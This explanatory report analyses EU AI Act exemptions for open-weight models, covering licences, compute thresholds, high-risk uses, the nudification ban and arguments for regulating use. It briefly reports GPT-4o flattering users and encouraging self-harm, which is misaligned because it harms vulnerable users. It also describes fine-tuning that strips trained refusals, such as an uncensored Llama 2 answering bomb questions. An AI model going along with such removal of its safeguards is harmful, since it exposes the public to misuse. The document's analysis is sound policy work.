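# Why legal exemptions for open AI models depend on use rather than weights

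## Open weights, licences and what triggers a legal duty

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek in China and OpenAI in the United States have both published such models, and other businesses build products on them, often without contacting the developer. Some laws largely exempt such a model until someone puts it to a regulated use, such as screening job applicants. The main example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 2(12), in the July 2026 wording given in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies them for a purpose that the Act singles out. People use several of the relevant terms loosely in ordinary speech, especially "open source".

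### Weights, and what a publisher gives up

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with a description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training sets the weights. The developer runs trillions of words of text through the model, repeatedly measuring how badly it predicts what comes next and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the numbers that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A person can learn very little by looking at the weights, but anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Seventy billion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive.

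Most people never handle such a file. They type into a web page, or their software sends a request through an API (a channel by which one program calls another). The company keeps the weights on its own servers, which run the model and send back an answer. It can therefore inspect requests, cut off a customer, or replace the model. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine without the publisher's involvement. Another company may also download the weights and sell access to the model from its own servers, in which case that company, not the publisher, controls the service.

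*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing model weights. OpenAI can publish a corrected version, but existing copies will keep working as before. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that fixes help only where the people running the model choose to install them.

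The publisher of an open-weight model may see a download count, but it cannot see what anyone asks the model or does with the answers. Taking the files down helps only a little, since people who already have them can pass them on. The US telecommunications agency NTIA cites the French company Mistral, which released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to one another. Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse that decision. Any steps a publisher wants to take against the risks, such as testing the model or trying it out with a limited group, must therefore come before release.

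### Three meanings of "open"

A model is open-weight if the public can download its weights, whatever the licence says. The licence may forbid commercial or military use, and people may ignore it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although Meta's terms expressly prohibited that.

For the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) interprets a free and open-source licence as one that grants four rights: to access the model, use it, modify it and redistribute it. A licence that lacks any of these does not qualify, which excludes research-only licences and those that require a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The Commission does allow a licence to require that users credit the author or pass the model on under the same terms. It also allows proportionate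 safety restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to the public. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, is stricter, because its definition of open-source AI requires freedom to use a system "for any purpose".

That definition also describes the fullest kind of release. Along with the weights, the publisher must supply the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If the publisher cannot share some of the data, it may describe that data instead. An outsider can run and change a model with the weights alone, but needs the code and data information to rebuild it or check how the developer made it.

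Tse and colleagues observe that most of the prominent models called "open source" are only open-weight. The term can have a quite different meaning in a statute than in a press release, so a company whose press release calls its model open source may not qualify for the statute's open-source exemption.

### Models, systems and modifications

Model weights do nothing by themselves. Recital 97 of the AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, describes models as essential components of AI systems (quoted in *AI Act Documents*). Under the recital, a model becomes a system, meaning a working product, only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface.

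The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not clear-cut. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 43 definitions of "AI model" and 83 of "AI system" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters (essentially the weights) and its architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The Open Source Initiative would also count the code that runs the model as part of the model. The AI Act defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, but it does not define an AI model as such.

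The distinction can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe the Chinese AlienChat case, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that the parts they had added around the model had led it to produce the material.

Giving a model different instructions can change its behaviour without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes to make it better at summarising them. Under the AI Act's guidelines, a person who changes someone else's released model is a downstream modifier.

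Fine-tuning matters for law partly because it can weaken safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from producing harmful output. Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and anyone running their own copy can easily switch these off. Others are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse. Fine-tuning can remove these trained refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models for this purpose. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened a model's safety training, so someone who modifies a model with good intentions may unknowingly pass on a less safe one.

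### Measuring the size of a training run

Lawmakers who want to single out the most powerful models need some way to identify them, and a common stand-in for power is training compute: the number of arithmetic operations that went into the training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For a standard large language model the Commission's guidelines give the approximation

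C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that the model processes. The six comes from counting operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

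6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

somewhat below the 10^25 at which, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model belongs with the most advanced.

A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used about eleven times as much text. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission asks for an estimate within 30 percent either way, a generous margin that would still not lift the 70-billion-parameter model above the threshold.

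### A hiring tool and the five parties behind it

Suppose a company, the developer, trains that 70-billion-parameter model and publishes the weights. A small consultancy, the downstream modifier, fine-tunes them on 100 million tokens of CVs and job descriptions. By the same formula, this takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/150,000 of the original training compute. The consultancy uploads the result to a hosting platform. A software vendor downloads it, adds an interface, connects it to applicant databases and sells it under its own name as a tool for ranking candidates. An employer buys the tool and interviews the top-ranked candidates.

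Under the AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the vendor is the provider of an AI system because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The employer is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The developer is also a provider, but of a model.

*Responsibility follows control* (Dries Buytaert, 2026) divides control over such a chain in roughly this way. The developer controls training, testing and release. The hosting platform controls what it displays about a model's origin and which files it checks. The builder of the product controls what data the system can reach and whether a person must approve its actions. The developer may never learn that the hiring tool exists, and an applicant whom the tool ranks last may never learn that someone else developed the model behind it.

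The vendor's legal duties depend largely on what it builds. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a tool that filters and ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision, but a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not. High-risk is the Act's most heavily regulated category of permitted uses. The vendor could build both tools from the same weights, but only the first would make it subject to the duties for high-risk systems, which begin to apply to hiring on 2 December 2027.

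### Four possible triggers

A legal duty applies only when some fact triggers it. For a chain like this one, a legislature can choose from four main triggers, and it can combine them.

1. The use. The duty begins when someone supplies a system for a listed purpose, or actually uses it for one. The AI Act leans heavily on the "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.
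2. The capability. The duty begins when a model can do certain things, as shown by tests or estimated from training compute, whatever anyone plans to do with it.
3. The act of publication. The duty begins when the weights become available to the public. A law can also run the other way and let publication remove a duty that would otherwise apply.
4. Commercial supply. The duty begins when someone provides a model or system in the course of business. This need not involve a price: the AI Act's definition of making a product available on the market covers supply in a commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of charge", and the Commission counts a download as readily as access through an API.

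In the hiring example, a rule about use would apply first to the vendor, because it offers the tool for ranking applicants. A rule about capability would apply first to the developer, because its training run produced the model's abilities. A rule about publication would also apply first to the developer, on the day it released the weights. A rule about commercial supply would apply first to the vendor if only sales count, or to the developer if free supply by a business counts as well.

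An exemption that depends on use lets a developer publish a model's weights without triggering the legal duty, which begins only when a vendor puts the model to use. By then the weights are public and nobody can recall them. It is unclear whether the duty would still fall on someone who can prevent the harm, and whether a regulator could find them in time.

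## The European exemption and the uses that end it

The AI Act's general exemption for open-source AI is one sentence, Article 2(12). In the current text, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to "AI systems released under free and open-source licences" unless someone places them on the market or puts them into service as high-risk systems, or as systems that fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency). The EU left this sentence unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, but it added to the list of prohibited practices, so the exemption now covers somewhat less than before.

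### Article 2(12), clause by clause

The exemption in Article 2(12) can help only those who build a working AI *system*. A file of weights is a model, and models have their own rules and their own exemption. The developer in the hiring example published only weights, so Article 2(12) does not help them.

The system itself must also be released under a free and open-source licence. A vendor that builds a proprietary hiring tool on openly licensed weights therefore cannot use the exemption for that tool.

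Two acts can end the exemption. Placing on the market means making a system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of business but not necessarily for money. Putting into service means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". An employer whose programmers build a candidate-ranking tool from open-source parts puts it into service without selling or publishing anything. A hobbyist who uploads a project outside any commercial activity does not place it on the market, and probably does not end the exemption.

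The exemption ends when someone supplies the system *as* a high-risk system, so the same code can be exempt when one company publishes it for sorting holiday photographs and regulated when another offers it to the police for identifying suspects.

Article 5 bans certain practices, including social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work. An open licence has never exempted anyone from these bans. Article 50 is less strict but applies far more widely. It requires providers to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, and to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. The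 fine for not adding them can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

Nearly every chatbot or image generator produces synthetic content, whatever its intended purpose. An open-source chat application therefore normally falls under Article 50 and loses the exemption as soon as a company publishes it.

This leaves the exemption with little practical effect. The systems it still covers are not high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules, and the Act hardly regulates such systems anyway. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service, puts them in a bottom tier labelled "not regulated". The main duty that Article 2(12) removes for their providers is the Article 4 requirement to take measures to support AI literacy among staff. The exemption is still useful to small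 open-source projects as reassurance.

Researchers can often rely on other exemptions in Article 2, whatever their licence. The Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to development work before release, except for testing in real-world conditions.

### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. The first is under product safety law, when the AI is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product, and an outside body must assess the product. The second is through a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement,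 migration, and the administration of justice and elections.

Both routes depend on the intended purpose, as the provider states it. A use outside that purpose counts as misuse, even if the provider could have foreseen it, and does not by itself make the provider's system high-risk.

A system in an Annex III area is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but its provider must document why. This exception does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate them.

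Suppose the vendor in the hiring example publishes its whole tool, including the interface, under an open-source licence. The tool is an AI system, and its licence qualifies for the exemption. The vendor supplies the tool in the course of business, so this counts as placing it on the market even though it is free. The vendor's website describes the tool as a way to rank job applicants. Selecting job applicants is an Annex III use, and the exception for minor tasks does not apply because scoring people from their CVs is profiling. The tool is therefore high-risk, and the open-source exemption no longer covers it.

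If the vendor instead published only the component that converts CVs into a common layout, and described it only as a converter, it would probably keep the exemption. If an employer then connected the converter to a ranking model, Article 25, which reassigns duties when somebody repurposes a system, could make the employer the provider.

The vendor does not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislature blamed the delay largely on missing technical standards, which are meant to tell providers how to comply. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one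 harmonised standard, on quality management.

Under the revised Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before their postponed start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that releases its ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could keep supplying it to private employers without ever meeting those rules. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

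### A system with no stated purpose

Many open-source systems have no particular purpose. A typical chat application lets the user talk to any model about anything, and its project page may describe it as a general assistant. A test based on stated purposes might seem to leave such a system exempt.

Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, by contrast, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose, and the system as high-risk, if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. The limits must appear "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all the provider's materials.

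This view is stricter than the one some lawyers have taken. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) starts from the position that the user of a multi-purpose system, such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT, chooses the use, and so defines the intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties. That position fits poorly with the Act's definition, which refers to the use intended "by the provider". But the draft also goes somewhat beyond the definition, because it treats a provider's silence as a sign of intention. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

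If the Commission's view holds, a developer who releases an open-source chat application and writes "use it for anything" has legally placed a high-risk system on the market. If the release also counts as commercial, the developer would have to meet the full set of duties for hiring, credit and other high-risk uses from December 2027. Adding "no hiring, no credit scoring" to the licence would exclude those uses, but it may also end the exemption, because a free and open-source licence is supposed to permit use for any purpose.

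Stating the exclusion in the licence would make it a prohibition, so the safest course is probably to state it only in the documentation and marketing, where it defines the intended purpose. The draft does not discuss how this applies to open-source projects, which would benefit if the final version did.

The same draft gives developers an odd incentive not to make their models easier to try. It applies to systems, so a developer who publishes bare weights with the same sweeping description is unaffected, but one who adds a simple chat window could become the provider of a high-risk system.

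### The separate rules for models

Articles 53 to 55 of the Act apply to general-purpose models, whatever anyone uses them for. As a rough test, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The 70-billion-parameter model in the hiring example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well above that threshold.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the EU AI Act lift some duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights and architecture, and information on how to use it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risks of the most advanced models.

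| Duty | Qualifying open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Lifted | Applies |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Lifted | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Lifted | Applies |
| Adopt a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |
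| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Not required | Applies |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the exemption covers some duties and not others. The legislature assumed that a developer who publishes weights, architecture and usage information is already being transparent, so it removed duties aimed at transparency. It kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training summary because an open release does not necessarily reveal what data the developer used or how it respected copyright.

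The reasoning is only partly convincing. Weights also do not reveal how a developer tested the model or what the tests found, which the authorities would have learned from the technical documentation. Companies building on the model lose less, since the published usage information must at least cover the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it.

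Systemic risk is where capability enters, since the Act presumes it above the 10^25 FLOP line. A developer whose model crosses the line, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that the model lacks the capabilities in question, and the Commission may also designate a model below the line. If the developer in the example had trained on 24 trillion tokens rather than 15 trillion, the total would have been

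6 × (70 × 10^9) × (24 × 10^12) ≈ 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP,

and the exemption would have gone, with the same licence and the same customers doing the same things. For systems, then, the European exemption depends mainly on use. For models it depends on the licence and on capability, and use hardly matters.

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no open-source exemption. The European Parliament added one in the negotiating position it adopted in June 2023. It covered free and open-source "AI components" unless a provider supplied them as part of a high-risk system or a system covered by the prohibition or transparency rules. Parliament's text explicitly excluded foundation models, its term for large models trained on broad data, so an open developer of such a model would have had the same duties as a closed one. The final Act of 2024 replaced "components" with "systems" and gave open general-purpose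 models a partial exemption unless they pose systemic risk.

### Which licences qualify

The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that the developer must grant the four rights of access, use, modification and redistribution without charging for them or otherwise monetising the model. A model fails this condition if it is free for academics but not for businesses, if users must buy support, or if people can get it only from the developer's own website, which carries paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for the model also counts as monetisation, unless the developer needs the data strictly for security. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the free model remains freely available and usable. Transactions between microenterprises do not count as monetisation.

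A non-commercial clause or a user cap can still disqualify a licence that passes this test. Proportionate safety terms based on objective criteria do not disqualify it. A developer may verify users' identities for security but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for instance by country of origin.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models from July 2024, is a good test of the European exemption. It lets people download, use, modify and redistribute the models without payment. It requires products to display the words "Built with Llama", a form of attribution that is probably compatible with the exemption. An attached policy forbids various uses, including military ones, and some of these prohibitions might be accepted as safety terms. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the models must request a separate licence,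 which Meta may refuse.

That clause can have affected only a handful of very large companies, but it disqualifies the licence for everyone because the Commission lists user thresholds among its examples of unacceptable terms. Meta must therefore produce the technical documentation for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, though it has until 2 August 2027 because they were on the market before August 2025. Meta reported training the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so that model is presumed to have systemic risk and would not qualify for the exemption under any licence.

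Meta's later terms for Llama 4 are further from qualifying because they withhold rights to its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people and companies based in the EU. By contrast, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no user cap or non-commercial clause.

These conditions are the Commission's interpretation of the articles on models. Article 2(12) uses the same phrase, "free and open-source licences", for systems, but it doesn't list the rights a licence must grant or require anyone to publish weights. A court might well give the phrase the same meaning in both places, but a provider of a system with an unusual licence cannot be sure.

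### The new ban and open image models

The Digital Omnibus also added a prohibition to Article 5, aimed at "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into sexual images. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal of November 2025. It came from the Council and the Parliament, which each put forward a version in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and a breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

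Point (ba) of Article 5(1) prohibits anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that creates or alters "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexual activity. The only exception is for consent, which must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Point (bb) does the same for child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a defence, such as one for police work.

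Article 5(1a) narrows that wording, which on its own would cover almost any capable image generator. A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose. Otherwise, the provider breaks it only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

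Suppose a company openly publishes a general image model, trained on a broad collection of pictures and advertised for illustration. Article 2(12) does not exempt it from the ban in Article 5, because Article 5 is one of the exceptions. The company might reply that it published a model and that the ban concerns systems. That argument could succeed for a bare file of weights. But image models usually come with the code that turns a prompt into a picture, and recital 12 of the amending regulation, given in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, mentions open-source releases as one way of distributing a system. The legislature evidently expected the ban to reach some of these releases.

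This model is not intended for making intimate images, so the case depends on what it can do and how well its publisher has guarded it against that use. The recital lists possible safeguards: cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on reports. Most of these are weak or unavailable for a model that runs on other people's computers. Deleting a filter from the accompanying code, for example, is clearly not a significant technical modification. Cleaning the data and training the model to refuse are more durable safeguards.

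It is therefore probably illegal to publish a model that will undress people in photographs once its filter is off. Publishing is probably legal if the developer removed sexual images from the training data, so that a user would have to gather examples and retrain the model. The small add-on files that users of image models often share, which contain extra weights that give a model a new style or subject, are harder to classify. Making one takes technical work, but anyone can load one in minutes with almost none. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether a change made this way is "significant".

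The recital makes some allowance for open publishers. When people get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital gives "open-source releases" as an example. An open publisher cannot recall copies, but it could release a corrected version and take down the old one. The allowance concerns these later corrections. The safeguards in place at release must also be reasonable for the specific system, but they have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood as well.

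In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) warned that a ban could go too far for open-source AI, and argued that providers with proper safeguards should not be liable when a third party breaks through them. The final text largely meets that objection, although much now depends on which safeguards count as adequate. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report.

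The ban on providers may also fail to cover image models published before December 2026. Placing a model on the market means making it available for the *first* time, so the publisher of an older model can argue that it did this before the ban existed and that later downloads do not count as new placements. If that is right, only the ban on use applies to many of the open image models already in circulation.

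The ban on use applies when a deployer uses a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, even if the system itself is lawful. A business that makes and sells such pictures using an open model with good safeguards therefore breaks the ban. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity. If someone downloads a model at home and uses it to make intimate images of a neighbour, the AI Act doesn't apply to them, and only other law does, chiefly national criminal law.

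## The argument for regulating use, premise by premise

A defender of use-based rules can accept that the AI Act does not cover a home user who makes intimate images of a neighbour. On this view, the wrong is what the user did, so the law should deal with the user and leave the model's publisher alone. The full argument has six premises, which different authors have defended separately.

1. Whether a model does harm depends largely on where and how people use it.
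2. The same weights serve harmless and harmful uses, so a rule on the weights burdens both.
3. The publisher neither knows about nor controls later uses.
4. The party who deploys a system built on the model does.
5. Legal duties should fall on whoever has knowledge and control.
6. Open release brings benefits that a duty on publishers would reduce.

The conclusion is that using a model should trigger legal duties and publishing its weights should not. The word "largely" in the first premise matters because, if some harms depend mainly on what a model can do, the conclusion holds only for the others.

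### Harm depends on use (premise 1)

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), states this premise best. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that lure people to a malicious website or attachment. A phishing email may mention a close deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to when it drafts the email. A developer would have to stop a model from writing emails at all to make sure it could not write phishing emails.

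They make much the same point about biological weapons. Most of what an attacker would ask concerns ordinary laboratory biology, so a model that gave attackers no help at all would have to refuse to help any bioengineer. Propagandists can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

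Some output is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They first said the same of nonconsensual intimate images, but withdrew the claim after a reader pointed out that a model cannot verify consent. A developer can still train a model to refuse all nudity, which they consider a worthwhile tradeoff because it inconveniences honest users far less than a refusal to write emails would. The EU's nudification ban makes a similar compromise by including an exception for consent and requiring safeguards.

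Capabilities that would be dangerous if widely available are a harder case for regulating use. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit undiscovered weaknesses in software. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that existing cyber defences could quickly become inadequate as a result. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang might make the same request of such a model, which could not tell them apart. An open publisher could not separate them either because, as Tse and colleagues observe, a single open-weight release reaches every kind of user at once, with no way to exclude some. The publisher can only decide whether to release the weights at all, and that decision has to depend on what the model can do.

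In a direct reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. Research by Tse and colleagues supports this. They report that when developers filter hazardous material from the training data, the models resist malicious fine-tuning much better than models patched after training, and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete, because a user can still give the model the missing information. But it stays in the weights after release, and only the developer can provide it.

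### One set of weights, many uses (premise 2)

The developer in the hiring example could hardly remove the model's ability to rank job applicants without also damaging its ability to rank search results or compare insurance quotes. A rule that made the developer prevent discriminatory hiring would therefore burden all the model's users, most of whom have nothing to do with hiring. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) makes the general point by calling openness "merely a distribution property". Openness describes how people get a model, but a regulator also needs to know who can change it, where it runs and who oversees it.

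This premise is a strong argument against bans and against rules that would make a developer remove a general ability, but a much weaker one against a duty to test. Checking before release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon takes time and money, but it doesn't change the hiring tool.

Small publishers might not be able to afford the tests, which is a reason to limit the duty to more powerful models. Even a prominent opponent of exemptions accepts some such limit. Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, wants the same rules for open and closed models, but says that not every open model is a threat and proposes criteria for identifying the riskier ones. Some of the thresholds are low. Any model that cost more than $100,000 to train would count, including many modest projects.

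### Who knows and who controls (premises 3 to 5)

The third premise is largely true of any open model after release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note one partial exception in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A company that specialises in running models for customers knows which models it runs, so a publisher might arrange some monitoring with it.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, concludes that legal duties should reflect "an actor's actual knowledge and control". Slater's example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. This suits Apple's iOS and Microsoft's Windows, but volunteers maintain some versions of Linux, a free operating system, and these may have no central user accounts. After open-source developers objected,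 legislators revised the text to leave out anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Slater concludes only that open projects' duties should match what they do, not that the projects should be exempt from regulation.

Two ideas support the knowledge-and-control principle. The first is that it seems unfair to punish people for something they could neither know about nor prevent. The second, which comes from the economic analysis of law and which Narayanan and Kapoor mention briefly, is that responsibility should fall on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the hiring tool, both ideas favour placing the duties on the vendor and the employer. The vendor can check whether its tool ranks men and women with similar CVs differently, and the employer can have a person review the rejections,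 whereas the developer would have to anticipate how every employer might use its model.

A vendor knows how its product is used better than it knows the underlying model. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the products built on it, which may all fail in related ways. A vendor may need information from the model's developer to find such a flaw.

The principle can also count against publishers, depending on when one applies it. A publisher controls almost nothing after release, but until then it has full control of the model and is the last party able to test it and withhold it.

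Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote Tse and colleagues' framework, used this control when it released GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first had vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

A publisher can also learn much about misuse before release by fine-tuning its own model for harmful purposes, as an attacker would. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b's resistance to tampering before publishing the model in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risks. The best models on that test came within five points of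 OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

Harris argues for liability based on this sort of foresight. Meta published its Llama 2 model in 2023 with a 27-page guide to responsible use, and someone else soon released "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features. One of Harris's students installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and got compelling, though not fully coherent, answers to questions such as how to build a bomb. Because nobody can recall a published model, Harris calls release "an irreversible imposition of risk upon society". Harris would make developers liable for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and place some liability on the websites and cloud companies that host the models.

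Without some limit, this would make publishers liable for nearly everything. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can misuse any model. The maker of a kitchen knife can foresee stabbings too. A court would have to consider how serious and likely the harm was, and how much the release added to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, should morally bear some of the cost of the bad ones, but they see no legal tool that would make developers do so.

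The fourth premise, that deployers have control, helps only if deployers are willing to use that control or fear the consequences of not using it. An employer has an address, a reputation and records that a regulator can demand. Criminal gangs and hostile intelligence agencies already operate outside the law, and Harris calls open-source licences "meaningless" against them. Crowbars can stay legal even though burglars ignore the law, because a burglary does limited damage and the police catch enough burglars to deter some of the others. That reasoning is weaker for an engineered pandemic, where the damage could be far greater and catching the culprits afterwards would do little to make up for it.

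### What open release is worth (premise 6)

With an open model, a hospital can summarise patient records on its own computers without sending them to anyone. Researchers can study the model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult with closed models because companies regularly retire them. Kapoor and colleagues add that open weights let many people, rather than one company, decide how a model should behave. They also acknowledge that some research needs the training data as well, and that open models are unlikely to make the market for AI chips less concentrated.

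Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with countries that cannot train advanced models. Gomes cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centres with the specialised chips used for AI in only 30 countries. For most others, downloading someone else's model is one of the few ways to have one under local control. Gomes argues that if governments restrict access without offering an alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. Regulators would then see less, and the risk would have moved elsewhere.

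The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both involve people getting round restrictions on things that already exist. They are weak evidence of what would happen if a developer did not publish a model, since people cannot share a file they do not have.

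Gomes also accepts that limiting access can reduce real risks where capabilities are extreme, and proposes building checks into AI chips and making commercial distributors of open models liable for foreseeable harm. The paper therefore supports the premise that open release is valuable, but not the conclusion that the law should regulate only uses.

Another benefit is a wider spread of power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that if only those able to train the largest models, or willing to steal them, had access to the technology, they could become more powerful than any state. The Stimson Center similarly argued that restricted access to Mythos would concentrate power in a few Silicon Valley companies and leave vital infrastructure unprepared for AI attacks.

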